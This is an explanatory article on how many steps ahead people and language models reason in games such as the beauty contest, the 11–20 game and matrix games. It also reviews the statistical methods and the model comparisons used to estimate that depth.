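# How many steps ahead language-model agents reason about other players, and whether stronger models reason deeper

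## Reasoning about what others will choose, and how people do it

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by working out what others will do. People need it when the result of their choice depends on other people's choices, as in bidding at an auction, setting a price or negotiating a contract. The others are reasoning in the same way, so a shopkeeper who wonders what her rival will charge also has to ask what the rival expects her to charge, and there is no obvious place to stop. Each round of "what will they do, given what they expect" counts as one step, and the number of steps behind a choice is its depth of reasoning. Economists have measured this depth in people since the 1990s, mostly with a few very simple games. Researchers who study language models use the same games and vocabulary, with the human results as a baseline.

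### The beauty contest

The best known of these games, the beauty contest, gets its name from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 likened the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest. In the experimental version, players simultaneously pick a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to a fraction p of the average of all the numbers wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it. Everyone knows p beforehand, and it is usually 2/3.

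A player who has no idea what the others will do might treat their numbers as random, expect an average of about 50, and write down two thirds of that, 33.3. A player who expects the others to reason this way writes down two thirds of 33.3, which is 22.2. Further steps give 14.8 and 9.9, and the guesses approach 0 without reaching it. After k steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)^k. The starting value, 50, is the level-0 anchor, the assumed choice of a player who does not think about the others. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, justified using 50 because it is the average of random choices and the number in the range that most readily comes to mind.

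Each guess in the sequence is a best response, the choice with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. Strictly, a player's own number also pulls the average down, so in a group of fifteen the best response when the others average 50 is about 32.6, but Nagel found no sign that her subjects made this correction. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. At p = 2/3, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because if anyone picks a positive number, whoever picked the highest could do better by going lower.

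Players can also reach 0 without an anchor. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and no rational player chooses a number above that. If all players see this, the target cannot exceed 44.4. If they all know that everyone sees it, the target cannot exceed 29.6, and further steps lower the limit toward 0. The argument requires common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. If any of these layers is missing, the limit stops falling before it reaches 0.

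Many arguments about conflict and bargaining between advanced AI systems start from this assumption. They posit fully rational agents who know each other to be fully rational, then derive which threats are credible or what settlement the two sides will reach. If real agents stop after two steps, or expect their counterparts to stop, these conclusions need not hold, even where the agents are equally capable. For more everyday stakes, Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, point to trading, supply-chain and negotiation agents, all of which have to anticipate other programs or people. They suggest that users of a less sophisticated model may be open to exploitation by users of a more sophisticated one.

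### Two models of limited reasoning

The level-k model assigns each number in the sequence 50, 33.3, 22.2 to a type of player. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-k player best-responds to the belief that all others are at level k−1. As in Nash equilibrium, every player above level 0 responds optimally to her beliefs, but those beliefs need not be correct. Oddly, a player's beliefs about the others become less accurate as she reasons more deeply. A level-5 player, for example, is convinced that everybody else is at level 4, when almost nobody is in any ordinary group.

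Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, removed this oddity. In their model, a player who takes k steps best-responds to a mixture of players who take 0 to k−1 steps, and judges their relative proportions correctly. Her only error is to assume that nobody else takes k or more steps, which Camerer and colleagues attribute to overconfidence and to people's poor sense of their own mental limits. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. This formula reflects the idea that each further step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer and fewer players take it. Researchers fit the model by finding the τ that makes the observed choices most probable.

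Take τ = 1.5. About 22% of players then take no steps and 33% take one. A player who takes two steps knows of these two groups only, and rescales their shares to 40% and 60%. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of it, 26.7. A level-2 player, who believes that everybody else writes 33.3, guesses 22.2. The gap widens quickly when one carries the calculation further:

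| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

In the bottom row, a cognitive hierarchy player who can reason any number of steps still guesses well above 0. She chooses the best reply to the actual players, and once she predicts them roughly correctly, further steps hardly change her guess.

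### The 11–20 game

The beauty contest has the drawbacks that only one player wins the prize and that players must do some arithmetic, even if it is easy. *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a simpler game. Each of two players requests an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and receives it. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an additional 20 shekels.

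The natural starting point, level 0, is to request 20, the most a player can get without thinking about the other player. The best reply to 20 is 19, which pays 39. The best reply to 19 is 18, and each further level is likewise one shekel lower. According to an earlier abstract of the study, listed under Arad, the levels are the same if the level-0 player picks at random. Level 1 is still 19 in that case, because a request of 19 brings 21 on average (19 plus a one-in-ten chance of the bonus), while requests of 20 and 18 each bring 20.

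No single request is an equilibrium, because if both players make the same request above 11, each would gain by asking for one shekel less, and the best reply to 11 is 20. In equilibrium, players randomise with probabilities that make every request they use worth 20 shekels on average: 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% each for 16 and 15. Half of all requests would therefore be four or five steps below 20. But Arad and Rubinstein report that almost all their subjects showed at most three levels of reasoning, and that making the level-0 choice more attractive did not make them reason more deeply. Because the best reply is so easy to find and self-interest seems to be the only motive, the earlier abstract proposed the game as a test of the upper bound on depth of reasoning in a population.

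### How far people go

In Nagel's experiments, groups of 15 to 18 students sat far apart in a classroom and played for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about 13 dollars. Four groups, 67 people in all, played with p = 2/3. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, the first and second steps down from 50. Few fell between those two numbers, and at most about one in ten were at the third step or beyond. The clusters fit steps from 50 better than the elimination argument, which starts from 100. The evidence for this is clearest in the groups with p = 4/3, where guesses still clustered around the steps from 50 even though the elimination argument rules out no numbers.

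Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after every round. Guesses fell steeply. In the four groups with p = 2/3, the medians went from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. But when the previous round's average is used as the new anchor, the most common choice stayed at about two steps in every round. Nagel therefore rejected the idea that the students had learned to think further ahead; they were reasoning about as far as before, from a lower anchor each time. She preferred a simpler explanation, that players whose guess had been too high relative to the anchor tended to aim lower next time, and those whose guess had been too low tended to aim higher. In groups with p below 1, that rule matched 73% of the adjustments on average.

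*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2002, compared laboratory groups with three contests in the press to see whether people with more time, larger prizes or better training would reason more steps ahead. The *Financial Times* contest drew 1,476 entries, with an average of 18.91 and a winning number of 13. The Spanish business daily *Expansión* drew 3,696, with an average of 25.47 and a winning number of 16.99, and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* drew 2,728, with an average of 22.08 and a winning number of 14.7. All three distributions had peaks at 33, at 22 and at the equilibrium, with little of note between the equilibrium and the second or third step. In the comments that readers sent in, Nagel and colleagues found nobody who had stopped at exactly four steps.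 The title refers to this pattern, in which people take one step, two or perhaps three, or else follow the sequence all the way to the equilibrium.

They then fitted a mixture of distributions to each pool of players, one for each depth, and estimated the following shares.

| Players | Number | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
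| Undergraduates, in class | 138 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Undergraduates, a week at home | 119 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 25% | 12% | 19% | 13% | 30% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Economists and game theorists | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

The shares in the last column are larger than the shares of people who chose 0, because the curve that represents equilibrium play is centred on 1 and wide enough to include guesses up to about 10. Among the theorists, a pool that also included a class of game theory students, between 20% and 40% chose 0 in each session. Training clearly matters, but the case that extra time leads to equilibrium choices is weaker than Nagel and colleagues make it. They point to the rise in these choices from none in the laboratory to about 7% among students with a week to decide, yet by their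 own estimates students who answered in class chose the equilibrium twice as often as those who took the question home. The week at home seems instead to have added a third step of reasoning.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of beauty-contest data and found a median of 1.61. They found that values between 1 and 2 also accounted for the results of nearly 100 other games, and proposed 1.5 as a sensible default. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a paper about prompting language models to reason in levels, uses a different scale and puts the depth of financial newspaper readers at 1.91.

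In some games, such shallow reasoning still leaves people close to equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Even the first time people play, the number who enter is close to the number the market can hold, and a cognitive hierarchy model with a similar τ also reproduces this result.

### When a player could go further and does not

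Past a certain point, reasoning more steps ahead hurts a player, and that point depends on how far the other players reason. In Nagel's experiment, the average guess was 36.73, so the target was about 24.5. A guess of 22.2 would have missed it by 2.3, a guess of 33.3 by 8.8, and the equilibrium guess of 0 by 24.5. A player who guessed 50 without any reasoning would have done hardly worse than the equilibrium player, missing by 25.5. The newspaper contests drew more sophisticated entrants, but the winning numbers were between 13 and 17, so 0 lost there too. In the 11–20 game, a player who goes five steps down to 15 against an opponent who requests 18 gets 15 shekels. Going three steps down would have earned 37, and going no steps down would have earned 20.

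Nagel and colleagues drew 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had described the full chain of reasoning down to 0, so ability evidently did not limit their guesses. Twenty-one of them chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 chose a larger number because they did not expect everyone else to have reasoned as far, but 19 of these still guessed too low, choosing numbers below 10 when the winning number was 14.7. Nagel and colleagues attribute guesses at the equilibrium to false consensus, the tendency to assume that others reason as we do. One school class in Göttingen discovered in its mathematics lesson that the multiplication by two thirds could go on forever, argued heatedly about how many readers would notice, and submitted 0.0228623.

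Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers said that they had run the contest beforehand among friends, relatives or pupils. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, against 14% of all entrants. One man organised an internet trial with 150 players, found a winning number of 14.81, submitted 14.2 and narrowly missed the prize. His advantage over the other readers was knowing where they would stop reasoning, which he could not have learned by reasoning further about rational players.

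A player may therefore stop at the second step because she cannot go further, or because she believes that the others stop at the first. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models do not distinguish these cases, because they give each player a single number that sets both how far she reasons and how far she thinks the others do. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) separates the two. In its model, people act as if they weighed the benefit of another step, which depends on the stakes of the game, against the mental effort it takes, which depends on their own sophistication. This determines how many steps a player can reason, but her choice also depends on her beliefs about her opponents' reasoning. Someone who could manage five steps but takes her opponents for level-1 players will write 22.2, as will someone who can manage only two, whoever the opponents are. If both then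 learn that they are facing game theorists, only the more capable player can choose a lower number.

In the two-player beauty contest with p = 2/3, a player doesn't need to predict the other's choice. The target is always nearer to the lower number, so 0 can never lose, and anyone who reasons one step from the rules should choose it. Camerer and colleagues report more zeros with two players than with three, but far fewer than their model predicts. Doubts about the opponent can't explain guesses above 0, so at least part of the shortfall must come from people not seeing the answer.

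In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) also found a link between ability and depth of reasoning. They had 394 students choose whole strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players gain from lasting cooperation but each is tempted to cheat, and asked them what strategies they expected from others. They needed both answers because two students can make the same choice for different reasons, which is a problem for any attempt to infer depth of reasoning from behaviour. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to count as level 2 than as level 1, and the whole group shifted the same way with experience. Most earlier studies they cite also found a link with ability, but Georganas and colleagues (2015) found almost none.

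## Inferring a model's depth from its choices

A language model that answers 22 in the beauty contest may have reasoned two steps down from 50. It may instead have learned from its training data that 22 is a common answer, or picked it by chance. Researchers see only the answer and, for some models, a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. To infer depth from the answers, they have to assume what a player at each depth would choose and how far actual answers stray from that choice.

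### Fitting levels to repeated answers

The method is the same as in the experiments with people, except that one model's repeated answers replace those of a group of subjects. Kader and Lee had each of six models play the beauty contest 100 times, each time in a separate prompt. They first checked that the models understood the rules and could name a best response once they knew what the others had chosen, asking each question 25 times. Without this check, a model that cannot work out a best response would look like one that ignores its opponents. In a harder two-player guessing game, two of the six models got the best-response questions wrong almost every time, so Kader and Lee left them out.

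The next step is to write down each level's predicted choice, which for p = 2/3 gives the familiar sequence down from 50. Few answers fall exactly on these numbers, so Kader and Lee treat each answer as a predicted choice plus a random error. Let s_k be the share of answers that come from level k, g_k that level's predicted choice, and h(e) the probability of an error of size e. The probability of seeing the answer x is then

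s_0 h(x − g_0) + s_1 h(x − g_1) + s_2 h(x − g_2) + …

Maximum likelihood estimation multiplies these probabilities over all 100 answers and finds the shares that make the product largest. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, an answer of 25 is about 3.4 times as probable from a level-2 player, who would have missed 22.2 by 2.8, as from a level-1 player, who would have missed 33.3 by 8.3. The answer therefore shifts the estimated shares toward level 2, though a level-1 player could still have given it.

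Researchers who want a single number fit the cognitive hierarchy model instead, in which τ alone sets both the share of players at each level and the predicted choices. The two fits can disagree about the same answers. In the 11–20 game, the estimated shares put Google's Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0 at or above human subjects, but its τ is 1.00, compared with 3.14 for the humans. Kader and Lee attribute this to the model's Poisson distribution, which cannot reproduce answers with several separate peaks.

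Estimates of human depth also depend on the fitting procedure. For Nagel's students at p = 2/3, Kader and Lee estimate τ at 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 1.09, even though almost half of those students guessed close to 33.3 or 22.2. Camerer and colleagues found a median τ of 1.61 across their beauty-contest data. Published values can therefore differ by a step or more because of the fitting alone, so comparisons are safest within one study.

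Kader and Lee's confidence intervals need care too, because they treat the answers as independent. They come from redrawing the collected answers at random many times and repeating the fit. But 100 answers to one prompt reveal much more about that prompt than about how the model would respond to another wording or game. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, redrew whole blocks of trials that shared a game, a condition and a depth. This made their intervals for single models about four times as wide as when they assumed independence.

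### Separating shallow reasoning from imprecise choice

A player may predict the other's choice correctly and still not always choose the best reply. If the statistical model doesn't allow for these errors, they can look like shallow reasoning. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues tested 22 language models on 13 matrix games, in which a table gives the payoffs for every combination of choices. They fitted a truncated quantal response model, which has separate parameters for depth and precision.

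The share of players at level k, f(k), follows the same Poisson formula as in the cognitive hierarchy model, and a level-k player again expects a mixture of all lower levels. From this mixture she computes the expected payoff U_k(a) of every action a. She then chooses a with probability

P_k(a) = exp(γ k U_k(a)) / Σ_b exp(γ k U_k(b)),

where the sum runs over all her actions b. Under this logit rule, a higher expected payoff makes an action more probable without making it certain. The overall probability of the action is P(a) = Σ_k f(k) P_k(a). Jia and colleagues collected 30 answers per language model and game, counted how often each action a occurred, c(a), and searched for the τ and γ that maximise Σ_a c(a) ln P(a).

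The parameter τ is the average number of steps, and γ is how strictly players follow expected payoffs given their beliefs. At γ = 0 they choose at random, and as γ grows they approach best response. Because the exponent contains k as well as γ, the formula makes level-0 players always choose at random and deeper players follow expected payoffs more strictly. The value of γ also depends on the size of the payoffs, as Jia and colleagues note. For GPT-4o it is 4.08, 1.49 and 0.60 in three versions of a competitive game whose highest payoffs are 3, 10 and 20, respectively.

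In their baseline cooperation game, for example, each player chooses a risky or a safe action. If both take the risk, each receives 8, but a player who takes it alone receives 0. The safe action yields 7 if the other player takes the risk and 5 otherwise. Let τ = 1.5 and γ = 1. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, so the risky action is worth 4 on average and the safe one 6. The logit rule turns this gap of 2 into an 88% probability of playing safe. A level-2 player expects 40% of players to choose at random and 60% to be level-1. Her gap is 3.4, and the logit rule doubles it because k = 2, so she plays safe more than 99% of the time. Over all levels, including the 22% of players who choose at random, the predicted share of safe choices is 85%.

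The same 85% follows from τ = 1.2 with an extremely high γ, and from τ = 3 with γ = 0.25. A population of shallow, precise players would thus produce the same data as one of deep, careless players. Both players face the same payoffs in this game, so the answers amount to a single percentage, which cannot determine two parameters.

The method works even less well for a language model that always takes the risky action, which can earn each player 8. At every level above 0, the safe action has the higher expected payoff, so no combination of τ and γ predicts the risky action more than half the time. The best fit is therefore γ = 0, which treats successful coordination as random choice. When γ = 0, every level chooses at random, so every value of τ fits equally well and the reported value is meaningless.

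Such cases occur in the results. Claude 3 Opus has the fourth-highest τ of the 16 models in the main comparison for this game, 3.39, but its γ is 0 and its fit is no better than chance. OpenAI's o1 ties for the highest τ in both games with uncertain payoffs, although its fit is at chance in one and almost at chance in the other. Jia and colleagues count both games among o1's six first places. They publish γ and the quality of fit so that readers can spot such cases, but they rank the models by τ alone.

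### When several levels make the same choice

More data would not help distinguish two levels that lead to the same action. Suppose two players claim parts of a pool of ten coins, and each receives her claim only if the two claims add up to ten or less. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player does best to claim the remaining three, and a level-2 player does best to claim seven. Every even level therefore makes the same claim. Zhang and Sarkar raise this objection to the negotiation game in *K-Level Reasoning*, in which players divide several kinds of items. Their proof assumes one round of simultaneous claims instead of the game's alternating offers, so it covers a simplified version of the game the language models played.

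The two-player beauty contest has a different flaw, which is that a player can find the equilibrium without thinking about the opponent's reasoning. The proof takes two lines:

- If x < y and p < 1, the target p(x + y)/2 lies below the midpoint (x + y)/2, so x is nearer to it and wins.
- Hence 0 beats every positive number and ties with 0, while a positive number loses to 0 and never does better than 0 against anything else.

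In the two-player version, 0 is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another choice and sometimes better. But a fit that counts steps down from 50 gives a very high estimate of reasoning depth for a player who answers 0. Kader and Lee obtained their highest τ for any beauty contest, 7.09 for o1, in this version. They count the result as support for their conclusions about strategic reasoning, arguing that going lower always helps in this game. The result shows that o1 found the right answer, but it doesn't establish that o1 reasoned through seven steps to reach it.

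Small matrix games allow little depth of reasoning of any kind. In a 2×2 game each player has two actions, so elimination ends once one action has been ruled out for each player. Zhang and Sarkar point out that the games in TMGBench, a benchmark built on 2×2 games, either take at most two rounds of elimination or cannot be solved that way. With two actions, a sequence of best responses also contains at most two different choices, so a player's choice can separate level 0 from level 1 but not identify any higher level.

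In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so every level from 1 upward defects. In the baseline version that Jia and colleagues used, o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 all have a γ of 5.0 and the same almost perfect fit, so their answers must have been nearly identical. Yet their values of τ are 0.14, 3.35 and 2.46 respectively. Under the published formula, the first value is incompatible with that fit, because with τ = 0.14 about 87% of players would choose at random and at most 57% of choices would be defections. Either the program handled level 0 differently from the formula or the table contains an error. Either way, the gap between 0.14 and 3.35 cannot reflect a difference in how deeply the language models reason.

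Every estimate depends on the choice of anchor. A guess of 29.6 is three steps down from 100 but lies between the first and second steps down from 50. Nagel's evidence for 50 came from people, and language models may not start from the same place. The anchor matters less in the 11–20 game, where assuming a random level-0 player leads to the same level-1 choice. However, Kader and Lee had to add a separate category for random answers in that game, because a request of 20 is a deliberate, safe choice.

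They also had to choose the highest level to count. In the 11–20 game they count up to level 4, a request of 16, and treat requests of 15 and below as random because few people go that low. But a model that had solved the game and randomised as the equilibrium requires would request 15 a quarter of the time, and those requests would be treated as random. According to Zhang and Sarkar, CHBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues (2025), also stops at level 4, because adding further levels no longer improved the fit. In the beauty contest, Kader and Lee allow levels 0 to 4 and then only the equilibrium, a guess of 0. A guess of 6.6, five steps down, is closer to level 4, and a guess of 4.4, six steps down, is closer to 0, so one extra step can change a player's classification from level 4 to equilibrium.

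With p = 4/3 the scale is even shorter. The first two steps up from 50 give 66.7 and 88.9. The third would pass 100, the highest number allowed, so any player who takes three or more steps answers 100.

One remedy is to combine many games. Kader and Lee's harder guessing game, from Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), has 16 versions. In each, two players try to match a given multiple of the other's number, with different multiples and different permitted ranges. In one version, players at every level from 1 upward choose 500, so their answers cannot separate those levels, while in another, players at levels 0 to 11 all choose different numbers. Kader and Lee therefore fit each run of 16 answers as a whole, since two levels that predict the same answer in one version usually predict different answers in another.

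### Games that separate the levels

The other remedy is to build a single game in which no two levels choose the same action. In Zhang and Sarkar's definition of level-k distinguishability, a(0) is the anchor, a(k) is the best response to a(k−1), and the game separates levels up to a depth K if a(0), a(1), …, a(K) are all different. K is limited in every game with a finite number of actions, because the sequence must eventually repeat. If the sequence takes n different values, K is at most n − 1.

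Zhang and Sarkar adapted three known games to meet this condition up to depth 10. In their version of the 11–20 game, players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player, or 8 for exactly one less. Undercutting by one, the published solution to the original game, is a mistake here, and the levels run 70, 68, 66, down to 50. This regularity is a weakness, as Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge, because a model that works out the first step can multiply it by the number of levels and get the right answer without taking the steps in between.

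For this reason they also designed a new game, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a circle and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player receives her number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than her left neighbour's, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than her right neighbour's. A level-0 player picks 20, the most she can secure without thinking about her neighbours. A player at a higher level k believes that both neighbours are at level k−1 and compares three options: going 3 below the number she expects from them for the large bonus, going 7 above it for the small one if the range allows, or taking 20 without a bonus.

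| Level | Expected choice of both neighbours | 3 lower pays | 7 higher pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27 | out of range | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 24 | out of range | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 | out of range | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 25 | out of range | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 22 | out of range | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| 8 | 19 | 26 | out of range | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 23 | out of range | 13 |
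| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 20 |

The first three steps each go down by 3. At level 4, undercutting 11 would pay only 18, less than the 20 available without any bonus, so the best choice jumps to 18. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. Each step moves back three places, wrapping from 11 to 20, so the sequence covers all ten numbers once before it repeats. A model that kept subtracting 3 would give 8, 5 and 2 for levels 4 to 6, none of which is the best choice at any level.

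Level 10 has the same problem as the division game, because the correct answer is also the one a player who does not think at all would give. Models gave this answer in 230 of the 320 level-10 trials, and Zhang and Sarkar excluded all 320 from their accuracy figures for the game.

Even when each level of reasoning predicts a different number, a choice can be poor evidence of depth because it may match a level by chance. The ten values of the ring sequence are the numbers from 11 to 20, so half of all random picks from 1 to 20 would match some level, and a 13 picked carelessly would look like nine steps of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar therefore fix the opponent's level in advance, by describing it or by supplying a record of the opponent's past choices. Only one number is then correct in each trial, and a random guess has a one in twenty chance of being right. However, the test measures whether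 a model can reason to a required depth, which may be further than it would go on its own.

Zhang and Sarkar also estimate depth from the chain of thought. Another language model, which does not see the submitted choice, copies out the first model's written prediction of its opponent's choice. If the predicted choice belongs to level 4, the stated depth is 5, and the researchers can compare this with the depth implied by the submitted number. Agreement makes it less plausible that the number matched a level by chance, though it cannot prove that the written reasoning produced the choice. The researchers regard their measured agreement as an upper estimate, since confused chains of thought more often lack a clear prediction and are left out of the comparison.

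### Recalled answers

All of these methods assume that a model works out its answer rather than recalling it. But the beauty contest, the prisoner's dilemma and the 11–20 game all appear in textbooks and papers that are probably in the training data, often with the solution and the typical human choices. Recall can make the estimated depth too high or too low. A model that recalls the equilibrium of the beauty contest and answers 0 would look like a player of unlimited depth, while one that recalls that people usually guess 33 or 22 and answers accordingly would look like a typical human at level 1 or 2.

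In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced familiar games with tables of random whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, for both players' equilibrium strategies, each written as a list of probabilities, one for each action.

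Nie and colleagues scored the answers by exploitability, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. For proposed strategies p and q and a table A of the row player's payoffs, exploitability is max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (pᵀA)_j. The first term is the most the row player could earn against q, and the second is the least the row player could earn with p. The two are equal in equilibrium. They divided the difference by twice the range of payoffs and counted a game as solved if the best of four attempts scored below 0.10. In matching pennies, for example, if one player mixes evenly and the other always shows heads, the score is 0.25, which is above the threshold.

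The table gives the share of games solved, out of 50 of each size. The last column is an average over three training runs.

| Size of game | Original model | With three solved examples | Even mixing | Best worst case | After training on 2×2 and 3×3 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 34% | 10% | 18% | 72% | 100% |
| 3×3 | 18% | 2% | 4% | 74% | 97% |
| 4×4 | 20% | 0% | 16% | 38% | 78% |
| 5×5 | 2% | 0% | 4% | 28% | 61% |
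| 6×6 | 2% | not tested | 8% | 28% | 50% |
| 7×7 | 0% | not tested | 4% | 10% | 32% |

By contrast, Nie and colleagues describe the original model's accuracy on textbook games as perfect, and they conclude that it was recalling memorized solutions. Its accuracy dropped after it saw solved examples, which fits this view because it suggests that the model copied a pattern. Training on new small games then raised its success on larger ones it had never seen, so a model of this size can learn an approximate method that it did not have before.

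It is less clear how much of the gap comes from memory. The equilibrium of a textbook game is often a single action for each player, whereas many random games require exact probabilities, which take more arithmetic. The model also had to answer in a strict machine-readable format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced valid output in only 8% of cases under that format, and Nie and colleagues do not treat its near-zero score as a test of reasoning. The score also does not measure depth. The "best worst case" rule, which picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest, solves 72% of the 2×2 games without any belief about how the opponent reasons. A level-1 or level-2 player who best-responded perfectly to her beliefs would fail many of these games. The experiment therefore suggests that equilibrium play in a famous game does not prove a model can compute equilibria, but it provides little evidence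 about whether the model can take one or two steps of reasoning.

Changing the payoffs of a known game gives a sharper test, because the remembered answer becomes wrong while the difficulty stays about the same. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 or 0 for cooperating and 5 or 1 for defecting, depending on the other player's choice, one could raise the payoffs for cooperating to 6 and 2. Cooperation would then pay more whatever the other player did, and a model that still defected would be responding to the game's name or appearance. Georgousis and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Zhang and Sarkar report that models kept playing the standard strategy after the equilibrium had changed. If that is common, a correct choice in the standard version is weak evidence that a model reasoned about its opponent, even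 in a game where each level of reasoning would lead to a different choice.

Kader and Lee made a similar comparison in the beauty contest by changing p from 2/3 to 4/3. The estimated τ fell to 0 for five of their six models and to 0.95 for o1. They suggest the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. But the human estimate at p = 4/3 is only 0.36, and the shorter scale makes depth harder to detect in anyone, so the drop is weaker evidence of recall than it first appears.

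Memory cannot explain everything, because the four newer models that Zhang and Sarkar tested mostly came within one step of the required depth in games with altered or new rules when the prompt described the opponent's level. But a high τ from the standard beauty contest does not show how far a model would reason in an unfamiliar game. A difference between two models in the standard game may reflect how much text about it each was trained on, unless the difference persists when researchers change the rules.

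## One-shot guessing and money-request games across model generations

Kader and Lee compared standard language models, which answer directly, with reasoning models, which have had extra training in working through a long chain of thought first. The standard models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The reasoning models were a preview version of OpenAI's o1, Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode, and Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0. From the results in three games, Kader and Lee conclude that strategic reasoning was virtually absent until reasoning models arrived, and they call the change the "sharpest transition" in this ability so far. All six models are old by late 2026, but the experiments test the claim fairly directly because they apply one method to several games.

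### Six models in the beauty contest

The baseline prompt set p = 2/3 and told the model to act as a human decision maker playing with ten other humans. Kader and Lee then changed one feature at a time. They set p to 1/2 or 4/3, left the group size unstated or cut it to two, or replaced the average with the median. They collected 100 answers per model for each version and made the same estimates from earlier experiments with people. The table gives τ with 95% intervals and omits the two-player version, which players can solve without predicting the opponent.

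| Player | p = 2/3 | Median | p = 1/2 | Group size unstated | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 (2.23–2.46) | 1.09 (0.83–1.36) | 0.56 (0.56–0.79) | 0.83 (0.69–1.01) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 (2.87–2.87) | 2.87 (2.65–2.88) | 1.50 (1.31–1.57) | 1.26 (1.18–1.34) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 (0.79–0.91) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
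| o1 | 4.42 (4.00–4.77) | 4.00 (0.00–4.86) | 2.52 (2.52–2.99) | 3.43 (3.11–3.76) | 0.95 (0.74–0.96) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 4.00 (0.00–4.23) | 2.45 (2.39–2.54) | 2.83 (2.70–2.99) | 2.15 (2.10–2.21) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0 | 2.46 (2.39–2.72) | 2.46 (2.46–2.92) | 2.12 (1.99–2.12) | 2.22 (2.01–2.41) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| People | 0.00 (0.00–1.09) | 2.46 (0.00–2.46) | 1.08 (0.00–2.14) | 3.01 (2.91–3.12) | 0.36 (0.00–0.57) |

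o1's τ of 4.42 predicts an average guess of about 17.5. Four steps down from 50 would be 9.9, but the prediction is higher because players in the cognitive hierarchy model expect some of the others to stop early. GPT-4's τ of 2.39 predicts an average of about 27, so o1's two-step lead amounts to a difference of about ten points on a scale of 100.

When p is 1/2 or the prompt omits the group size, all three reasoning models have a higher τ than all three standard models. In the baseline, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, has a higher τ than Gemini Flash Thinking, and in the median version it has a higher τ than both Gemini Flash Thinking and Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-4's τ drops from 2.39 to 0.83 when the prompt omits the group size, although this doesn't change the sequence of best replies. The standard models come fairly close to the reasoning models in the most familiar version but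 fall behind after small changes. At p = 4/3, the reasoning models also lose nearly all of their advantage.

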